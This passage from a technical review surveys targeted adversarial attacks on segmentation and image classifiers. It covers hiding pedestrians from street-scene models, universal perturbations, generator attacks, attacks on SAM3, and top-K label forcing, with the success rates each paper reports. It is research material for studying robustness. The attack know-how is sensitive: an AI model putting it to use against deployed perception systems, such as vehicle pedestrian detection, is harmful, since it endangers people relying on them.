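As the weight increases, hiding each additional pedestrian pixel disturbs more pixels elsewhere. Moving from no weights to 0.9 hides another 29% of the pedestrian pixels and disturbs another 2% of the rest. In the 2% example, that is about 3,000 more hidden pixels and 10,000 more disturbed ones. Moving from 0.999 to 0.9999 hides only about 400 more and disturbs about 15,000 more. An attacker who only needs to defeat an emergency braking system might accept the extra disturbance, but one who fears a human observer might not. Metzen and colleagues thought the output at 0.9999 looked patchy enough to raise suspicion on closer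 inspection.

The attack also ignored a pixel while the model was more than 75% confident of the pixel's target label. Unlike ASMA's rule, this threshold leaves a margin, so a small disturbance is less likely to undo a pixel that already has its target label. Because of the threshold, many background pixels contribute nothing until the attack starts to disturb them, so pedestrians have more influence early on than the last column suggests.

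Much of the trade-off comes from using one pattern for every image. Perturbations made for individual images hid the pedestrians and preserved the other pixels almost perfectly. At a budget of 10, the universal pattern hid all the pedestrian pixels in its own training images but preserved only 87% of the others. Poor generalisation to new images can't explain that loss. Doubling the budget to 20 raised the preserved share to 89%, so the extra budget went towards preserving the background.

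A fixed target suits a universal perturbation better, because the desired output is the same for every image. Metzen and colleagues chose the mask of one Cityscapes scene as the target and used all 2,975 training images to train a perturbation that makes the network output that mask. On validation images, 60.9% of predicted pixels matched the target at a perturbation budget of 2, 80.3% at 5, 91.0% at 10 and 96.3% at 20. The perturbation contained a faint version of the target scene, and the network output something close to the target mask even when given only the perturbation.

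These figures include pixels that would have matched without the attack, because most Cityscapes images have road at the bottom and buildings or trees at the sides. The paper doesn't report the match before the attack. The rise from 60.9% to 96.3% is still good evidence that one pattern can impose a mask with several classes on many images.

The patterns also worked on CamVid, another collection of street scenes, without further training. The pedestrian attack hid 84.5% of victim pixels and preserved 79.6% of the rest, and the fixed-mask attack matched 78% of its target.

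### Making objects appear and move

Chen and colleagues trained a second network, a generator, to produce a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker doesn't have to run an optimisation every time. The victim classes were person and rider, the target model was again FCN-8s, and no colour value could change by more than 10. An extra branch of the generator learned to segment the clean image, on the theory that both tasks require knowing where things are. On Cityscapes, the attack removed 75% of victim pixels with this branch and 63% without it.

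The table gives the share of pixels changed as intended, followed by the share of other pixels preserved.

| Dataset | Remove people | Add people | Move people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 74.7% / 91.4% | 91.3% / 92.8% | 67.7% / 88.7% |
| BDD100K | 66.6% / 97.1% | 68.7% / 92.5% | 66.5% / 90.6% |
| Mapillary Vistas | 68.4% / 96.4% | 78.7% / 88.6% | 56.1% / 85.4% |

On all three datasets, which show street scenes, adding people was easier than removing them, by 2 to 17 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suspected that the model can ignore context when the attack adds an object. The number of target classes may also matter, since the pixels of an added person all need the same label, while those of a removed person may need several. On Cityscapes, adding an object did slightly less harm to the other labels than removing one, although Chen and colleagues wrote that it does more.

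Moving people had the lowest success rate on every dataset. If removal and insertion didn't interfere with each other, the rate for moving should lie between their separate rates. It was practically equal to the removal rate on BDD100K, but it was below the lower of the two rates by 7 points on Cityscapes and 12 points on Mapillary. This is some evidence that an attack succeeds less often when it has to push pixels both towards and away from the same class.

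The generator may also have been too small to learn both jobs, as it was 4% of the size of the target network. A generator about twice the size of the target network removed more than 96% of victim pixels on Cityscapes, but the paper doesn't report its preserved rate separately. In later tests on two DeepLabV3+ models, moving was still the hardest task, with overall success of 81% to 85%, compared with 84% to 90% for removal and 87% to 97% for insertion.

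With about 91% of other pixels preserved, the universal pattern from Metzen and colleagues hid 83% of its victim pixels, compared with 75% for the generator from Chen and colleagues, although perturbations made for each image might be expected to do better. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues also removed riders and their measure appears to require the intended label, while Metzen and colleagues counted any label other than person as a success.

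### An empty photograph or a whole street

Rony and colleagues required their attack, ALMA prox, to match 99% of a target mask. The target was all background on Pascal VOC and a typical street with six classes on Cityscapes. The table gives the average largest colour change on Pascal VOC, in units of 1/255. The last two columns divide the change needed to match the target mask by the change needed to make pixels wrong in any way.

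| Model | Pascal VOC: any wrong label | Pascal VOC: all background | Ratio, Pascal VOC | Ratio, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.7 | not tested |
| FCN with HRNetV2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| DeepLabV3, adversarially trained | 2.17 | 0.54 | 0.2 | 3.9 |

Choosing the output made the attack easier on Pascal VOC and harder on Cityscapes. An all-background target is simple to specify because it describes a photograph with no object of interest. Background is plausible at every position, so the attacker doesn't have to decide on any shapes. Cityscapes has no such class, so an attacker who removes a car has to replace it with something like road, pavement or building, each of which is plausible only in certain positions. Rony and colleagues considered erasing one class and filling the gap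 with the neighbouring labels, but saw no general way to decide which class to erase.

Most Pascal VOC pixels are already background, so the targeted attack has few labels to change, which may explain part of the reversal.

The comparison can't show how much harder it is to steer towards six classes than towards one, because the two datasets have different images, resolutions and separately trained models, and the targets differ in how much they overlap with the clean prediction. The number of classes in the model is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the Pascal VOC models have 21 and the Cityscapes models 19. A fairer test would attack the same Cityscapes model with one-class and six-class masks that require the same number of label changes.

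The choice of attack also affects how hard the street mask seems to reach. On the adversarially trained Cityscapes model, ALMA prox needed an average change of 3.92/255, while FMN and PDPGD, which also minimise the perturbation, failed on every image. On an adversarially trained Pascal VOC model, however, PDPGD reached the all-background mask with an average change of 1.23/255.

The 99% rule would also be a poor test of a selective attack. If pedestrians cover 2% of an image, an attack could leave half of those pixels unchanged, preserve everything else and still match 99% of the target mask. Measuring the match rate separately for victim pixels and other pixels would reveal that failure.

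### Recent and promptable models

Few targeted results date from 2025 or 2026, and they rarely measure how well the attack preserves the other labels. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) put a patch on a traffic sign to make the model give the sign a chosen wrong label, such as building or traffic light. In one test, the patch had to produce one wrong label normally and a different one when a trigger object appeared nearby. It did both in 88% to 96% of cases on DeepLabV3, SegFormer and SETR.

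The loss gave pixels in the victim region a weight of 0.9 and all others 0.2, favoring the victim region much less strongly than the 2017 attack did. But Jiang and colleagues scored only the victim region, so their results don't show how much the rest of the scene changed. The success rates may also contain small errors. In two of the six settings, the rate for getting both labels right is higher than the rate for getting one of them right, which is impossible if both rates come from the same images.

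*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) includes a targeted attack on DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer. The most robust SegFormer kept about 70% of its clean accuracy, compared with about 80% for similar models under an untargeted attack. These figures don't measure how many pixels the model assigned to the attacker's chosen label.

Attackers can also choose victim and target classes through a backdoor attack, which tampers with the model's training. *ConSeg* (2025) uses a target mask that changes the victim class to one fixed target class and keeps every other label. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) pairs classes that are close in meaning. These attacks also aim to change some classes and keep the rest, but they alter the model, so they provide little evidence of what a perturbation can do to a normally trained model.

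Attacks on promptable models need a different definition of success. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever object the user indicates with a click or a box, but it doesn't assign the object a class. An attacker can therefore distort, erase or invent a mask but can't relabel a person as road. Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023), in *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, made SAM's mask for a given prompt resemble the mask of another image. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) reviews attacks on SAM, most of which try only to stop the model from segmenting objects.

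*MBA* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) attacked models that find an object from a written description. It aimed to make them predict an all-background mask, and tested each perturbation on descriptions it hadn't been optimised for. At a budget of 16/255 on the RefCOCO dataset, the attack succeeded in 84% of cases on EVF-SAM, 71% on DMMI and 35% on EVF-SAM2. An attack counted as successful if the predicted object shrank to less than a set fraction of its true area, apparently 30%, so part of the object could remain.

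Their results also show that overlap with an all-background target can be misleading. On EVF-SAM, the new attack scored 99% on this measure. An older attack scored 89% despite succeeding in only 5% of cases, because most of each image was already background.

SAM3, a later model in the series, accepts a short phrase such as "yellow bus" and outlines every matching object. It multiplies each candidate's score by the probability that the concept is present in the image. With a threshold of 0.5, a candidate with a score of 0.9 passes if that probability is 0.95 but fails if it is 0.3. An attacker can thus try to erase every instance of a concept by lowering this probability, without choosing replacement labels.

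Two attacks do this with universal perturbations. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reduced the average precision of SAM3's masks from 59.4 to 18.7 at a budget of 8/255. Attacking only the presence probability reduced it only to 57.3, and attacking only the candidates' own scores reduced it to 37.5. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduced average mIoU on text prompts to below 5% across SAM3 and related models.

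Both attacks try to make the model fail on any concept the user asks for. A selective attack would, for example, hide buses while leaving the masks for cars and pedestrians intact, which is not a goal in either paper. Wang and colleagues also left open whether a perturbation could make SAM3 find a concept that isn't in the image.

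## Does success fall as the number of targeted classes grows?

In image classification, success falls as an attacker tries to force more chosen labels at once, but a better attack can force more labels before success falls. A direct test for segmentation would vary the number of distinct labels in the target mask while keeping the model, images, attack, attack budget and area to be changed the same. None of the segmentation experiments described so far does this. Rony and colleagues tested one-class and six-class masks on different datasets and models. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of mask on the same models, but they varied the shapes, not the number of labels.

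The layout of the mask has to stay fixed too. If the attacker cuts a region into 12 equal strips and assigns them 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 new labels in rotation, the changed area stays the same, every label gets an equal share, and every boundary between strips separates two different labels. Any drop in success would then come from the number of labels or from which labels the attacker picked, and averaging over many random picks would even out the second effect.

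### Forcing several labels onto one image

The closest evidence comes from top-K attacks on image classifiers. A classifier scores every class for the image as a whole, and its top K labels are the K classes with the highest scores. In a targeted top-K attack, the attacker tries to fill those K places with chosen labels, whereas in an untargeted attack any wrong labels will do.

*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a black-box attack of this kind for an attacker who can see the model's class probabilities but not its gradients. The attack adds random noise patterns to the image, checks how each one changes the probabilities, and combines the patterns into an estimated gradient. In a targeted attack, if a pattern raises the lowest target-class probability, its weight is the number of target classes whose probabilities it raises, multiplied by the total of those increases.

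Suppose three target classes have probabilities of 0.12, 0.13 and 0.10. One pattern changes them to 0.13, 0.14 and 0.11, and another to 0.11, 0.12 and 0.11. Both raise the lowest probability by 0.01, but the first raises all three probabilities and gets a weight of 3 × 0.03 = 0.09, while the second raises only one and gets 0.01. Once the chosen labels fill the top K places, the attack searches for a smaller perturbation that keeps them there.

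Reza and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-50 with photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For comparison, they adapted Square Attack, an older method that adds blocks of noise at random positions and keeps those that help. The table gives success rates on 1,000 images with 30,000 queries and an L2 limit of 2, which is a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 1.3/255 per colour value. An untargeted attack counted as successful if the correct label left the top K.

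| K | Untargeted, new attack | Untargeted, Square Attack | Targeted, new attack | Targeted, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 62.4% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 85.0% | 39.1% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 72.3% | 26.5% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 92.6% | 66.8% | 15.7% | 1.6% |

Going from one label to four lowered the new untargeted attack's success rate by 7 percentage points and cut the targeted attack's by three-quarters. With a looser L2 limit of 6 and 40,000 queries, the targeted attack succeeded on 81.4% of images at K = 4.

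They then raised K much further on 100 images, with an L2 limit of 20, or about 13/255 per colour value. They describe the untargeted version of this test as replacing all K of the model's original top labels, which is stricter than removing only the correct label.

| K | Chosen labels | Any other labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 98% | 99% |
| 10 | 69% | 84% |
| 15 | 36% | not tested |
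| 20 | 11% | 71% |
| 30 | not tested | 54% |
| 50 | not tested | 30% |

This is fairly strong evidence that forcing more labels is harder for this attack, because the model stayed the same and the rates differ widely. The exact rates depend on how the attacker picks the labels. In the ImageNet tests, the chosen labels were the model's own top K predictions for a second photograph, so they tended to be compatible. Several kinds of bird that a model often confuses are probably easier to force together than unrelated labels such as a bird, a submarine and a wig.

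### A better optimiser moves the limit

Some of the fall comes from the attack rather than the model. Reza and colleagues measured how many queries their attack needed to first get the chosen labels into the top places. The median rose from about 1,800 at K = 1 to 5,700 at K = 5. With a cruder gradient estimate based only on the lowest target probability, it rose from the same 1,800 to 7,400.

White-box attacks show a much larger effect. In an ordered top-K attack, the chosen labels $t_1, \dots, t_K$ must also appear in a set order, so the logits have to satisfy

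$$\ell_{t_1} > \ell_{t_2} > \dots > \ell_{t_K} > \ell_j \quad \text{for every other class } j$$

Ranking $K$ target labels first in a set order takes $C-1$ comparisons among $C$ classes, whatever the value of $K$. An attack on a model with 1,000 classes must therefore meet 999 conditions whether it targets one label or twenty. But the conditions become much more restrictive as $K$ grows. If every ranking of the classes were equally likely, one in 1,000 would put the right label first, while only about one in $10^{30}$ would put the right ten labels first in the right order.

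*Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (Zhang and Wu, 2019) introduced this kind of attack and tried two losses. One extends the loss of Carlini and Wagner (C&W), a well-known attack from 2016 that compares the target's logit with the highest logit among the other classes. The other is the paper's own method, adversarial distillation, which sets a desired probability for every class and changes the image until the model's output resembles those probabilities. They correspond to logits of 10 for the first label, 9.7 for the second, 9.4 for the third and so on, with values near zero for the remaining classes in the simplest version.

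Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, pointed out a weakness in both losses. Suppose a model has five classes, the attacker wants the order 2, 3, 1, and the model currently ranks the classes 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three chosen classes are already in the right order, but classes 4 and 5 rank above some of them. The C&W loss pushes class 4 down and the three chosen classes up, but nothing in it preserves their order. The next step might produce 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, where the chosen classes are on top but in the wrong order. Adversarial distillation has a similar problem, and it also specifies scores for classes the attacker doesn't care about.

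Their alternative, QuadAttacK, works on the features $z$, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The logits are a linear function of these features, $Az + B$, so each comparison between two logits is a linear condition on $z$. At every step the attack finds the nearest features that meet all the conditions:

$$\min_{\hat z}\ \|\hat z - z\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that } A\hat z + B \text{ has the wanted order}$$

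This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably. The attack then changes the image slightly to move its features towards $\hat z$, and repeats the process. It has to deal with the hard, nonlinear part of the network only when working out how to change the image.

The table gives the average success rates with random ImageNet labels and 60 steps. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, and the other two are transformers.

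| Model | Adversarial distillation, K = 10 | QuadAttacK, K = 10 | QuadAttacK, K = 15 | QuadAttacK, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.0% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 25.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 51.1% | 99.6% | 98.5% | 91.8% |
| ViT-B | 0% | 84.8% | 70.6% | 59.6% |
| DeiT-S | 5.3% | 97.8% | 93.1% | 75.0% |

Adversarial distillation never succeeded at K = 15 or K = 20. On ResNet-50, it hardly ever controlled ten ordered labels, while QuadAttacK did so on nearly every image, so a low success rate can reflect the attack method rather than a limit on what a perturbation can do. QuadAttacK's success also falls as K grows, but the drop comes later and its size depends on the model. Going from 15 labels to 20 lowered its success rate by 69 percentage points on ResNet-50 and 7 on DenseNet-121.

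QuadAttacK ran about 13 times slower per step on ResNet-50, so equal numbers of steps don't mean equal computing time. But extra time helped the older method, adversarial distillation, only a little. It reached 20.2% at K = 10 with nine searches of 60 steps each. At the reported speeds, those searches take less time than 60 steps of QuadAttacK. Much longer runs might do better. In Zhang and Wu's tests at K = 5, nine searches succeeded on 81% of images with 30 steps each and on all of them with 1,000. Paniagua and colleagues didn't run the older methods for that long at K = 10.

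A success rate can also stay flat while the attack gets harder, because none of these white-box attacks has a fixed limit on the perturbation and the change to the image can grow instead. With nine searches of 30 steps on ResNet-50, QuadAttacK succeeded on 99.5% of images at K = 5 and 99.3% at K = 10, but the average L2 change rose from 1.61 to 3.55. Doubling the steps in each search reduced the average change at K = 10 to 1.94. Someone comparing different values of K therefore needs to report both success and perturbation size, and to check that the attack has run for enough steps to converge.

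### Why a ranked list is not a mask

In a top-K attack, all the chosen labels compete for the top places in the same list of scores. The probabilities add up to 1, so when 20 labels fill the top places, the lowest-ranked of them can't have a probability above 5%. The attack has to raise that label above 980 other classes without disturbing the 19 labels ahead of it.

A segmentation model scores the classes separately at each output pixel, and the attacker needs only one chosen label to rank first at each. The model can assign 99% probability to aeroplane at one pixel and 99% to person at another, so adding a class to the target mask doesn't require two chosen classes to outrank all the others at any pixel. The labels interfere only through the input colours and features that the pixels share. This sharing causes the gradient conflicts that Mao and colleagues studied.

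Top-K attacks are an extreme case in which every label depends on exactly the same input. Pixels at opposite ends of a street scene share much less of their input, so a mask with 20 classes in 20 well-separated regions could be far easier to produce than 20 labels for one photograph. Neighbouring pixels are closer to the top-K case, but the model can still rank the classes differently for each pixel.

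The two kinds of attack are also scored differently. A top-K attack that places 19 of 20 labels correctly counts as a failure, whereas a segmentation attack that gets 19 of 20 equal-sized regions right scores 95% pixel accuracy. All-or-nothing scoring makes the success rate fall as K grows, even if no label gets harder to place. If each label independently had a 95% chance of being placed correctly, all of them would be placed correctly 77% of the time at K = 5 and 36% at K = 20.

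This explains only part of the fall in the 2025 tests. Under the same assumption of independence, the targeted success rates of 98%, 69% and 11% at K = 5, 10 and 20 correspond to 99.6%, 96.4% and 89.5% per label. Each label became harder to place as others were added, but the per-label rate fell much less than the targeted success rate.

### More classes in the model, more successful attacks

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) seems to show the opposite. The study trained three ResNet-50 classifiers on chest X-rays. The first had two classes, "no finding" and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The next added mass, and the last added nodule as a fourth class. The study then ran four untargeted white-box attacks with a budget of only 0.3/255. The table gives each classifier's accuracy, so a lower number means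 a more successful attack.

| Attack | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99% | 90.01% | 84.26% |
| One gradient step | 16.26% | 10.07% | 3.01% |
| Basic iterative method | 1.60% | 0.72% | 0.19% |
| PGD | 0.56% | 0.30% | 0.08% |
| C&W | 0.49% | 1.84% | 0.17% |

Three of the four attacks succeeded more often with each added class. The exception was the C&W attack, which did not follow this pattern at three classes. At 1/255, the three many-step attacks reduced accuracy to zero on every classifier, so there were no differences to compare.

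The classifiers with more classes were also less accurate before the attack, which could exaggerate the trend. Dividing each classifier's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy roughly corrects for this. The trend remains under the one-step attack, where the classifiers with two, three and four classes kept 17%, 11% and 4% of their original accuracy. The differences under PGD are based on few images. About 47 of 8,383 test images were still classified correctly with two classes, 30 of 9,980 with three and 8 of 10,396 with four.

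Ma and colleagues concluded that medical datasets with more classes are more vulnerable. This fits the rival-class argument that each extra class gives an untargeted attack another possible wrong label. It doesn't conflict with the top-K results, because those experiments kept the number of classes in the model fixed and increased the number of labels the attacker had to produce.

But three classifiers, each trained separately on different data, can't show that the number of classes caused the trend. Radiologists distinguish a nodule from a mass mainly by size, so the fourth class is easy to confuse with the third, which also made the task harder. Adding a class that looks nothing like the others might have had much less effect.

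Ma and colleagues' main explanation for why medical classifiers are so vulnerable, that their networks are too large for simple tasks, doesn't predict the trend either. All three classifiers used the same network, so by that explanation alone the two-class classifier, which had the simplest task, should have been the easiest to attack.

### Which labels the attacker chooses

For a fixed number of labels, the choice of labels can make a large difference. Zhang and Wu ran ordered top-5 attacks on ResNet-50 with the five labels most like the correct one and with the five least like it. They measured likeness by comparing the class names in a language model's word vectors, where related words lie close together. They repeated the test with the five wrong labels that the classifier scored highest on the clean image, and with the five it scored lowest. Short runs had nine searches of 30 steps and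 long runs had nine of 1,000. Every long run succeeded, so the table gives their average L2 change.

| Five target labels | C&W, short run | Distillation, short run | C&W, L2 in long run | Distillation, L2 in long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most like the correct label | 80.0% | 96.5% | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| Least like it | 27.1% | 77.1% | 2.15 | 1.39 |
| Highest clean scores | 93.0% | 99.9% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
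| Lowest clean scores | 13.4% | 68.6% | 2.25 | 1.47 |

The classifier's scores separated easy labels from hard ones better than the word vectors did. This makes sense because a label that already scores high on the clean image needs a smaller increase, whether or not its name is related to the correct one.

These differences are nearly as large as the effect of targeting more labels. In long runs of adversarial distillation with random labels, going from one label to five raised the average L2 change from 0.47 to 1.35, a factor of 2.9. With five labels, targeting the lowest-scoring ones instead of the highest-scoring ones raised it by a factor of 2.3. The five highest-scoring labels needed a change of 0.65, less than half of what five random ones needed.

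Reza and colleagues found the same on a 20-class model trained to find several objects in Pascal VOC photographs. With an L2 limit of 4 and 40,000 queries, their attack succeeded on 96% of images when promoting the highest-scoring wrong label, 63% when promoting the lowest-scoring one, and 83% when promoting the two highest-scoring ones. Targeting the lowest-scoring label therefore reduced success more than adding a second label did, although the photographs in the two-label test also had two correct labels to displace instead of one.

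The target labels' original ranking can also change with K, which makes the effect of K look larger than it is. On the same 20-class model, with the L2 limit raised to 20, success fell from 100% at K = 1 to 61% at K = 5 and 2% at K = 9, even though the attacker always took the highest-scoring labels available. Under the paper's definitions, the K labels that the model originally ranked highest count as the true ones, so they can't be targets. The target at K = 1 is therefore the second-ranked label, while the targets at K = 9 are those ranked tenth to eighteenth. As K grew, the attack had to promote more labels, promote less likely ones, and displace more of the original labels.

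A segmentation test could have the same problem. If the attacker first replaces road with pavement and then adds sky, train and traffic light to the mask, each new class is less plausible in that position than the one before. Success could then fall even if the number of classes had no effect.

### Object size and area

Halmosi and colleagues also found that small objects are often easier to attack in adversarially trained segmentation models, even when large ones resist attack fairly well. In their example images, the attacks completely erased small birds but left much of a large one. They inferred this pattern from the gap between pooled and image-by-image mIoU and from the predicted masks, and didn't plot attack success against object size. The effect isn't visible in undefended models at the budget they used, because the combined attacks reduced accuracy to practically zero for objects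 of every size.

In Pascal VOC images, background pixels were also harder to change than object pixels. A PSPNet trained on SegPGD's adversarial images labelled 46% of all pixels correctly under attack but only 9% of object pixels. Even on clean images, it labelled only 38% of object pixels correctly. The effect was smaller on a better model from Croce and colleagues, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 71% on all pixels and from 89% to 56% on object pixels.

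An untargeted attack on an image with many classes may therefore look more effective because crowded scenes contain smaller objects. Small regions could instead make a targeted attack look less effective. To create a small bird, the attack must push a few pixels towards bird while the pixels around them stay background, whereas to erase one it can push the whole neighbourhood towards background.

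When each class in a target mask gets one region, adding classes changes either the size of each region or the total area. Suppose the model labels a photograph entirely as background, and the attacker wants it to predict objects that each cover 5% of the image. One object requires new labels for 5% of the pixels, and six objects of different classes require 30%. If the attacker instead keeps the total at 30%, one object can cover the full 30%, but six equal objects can cover only 5% each. The 12-strip layout avoids this problem because the strips stay the same size and the attacker changes only the number of different labels assigned to them.
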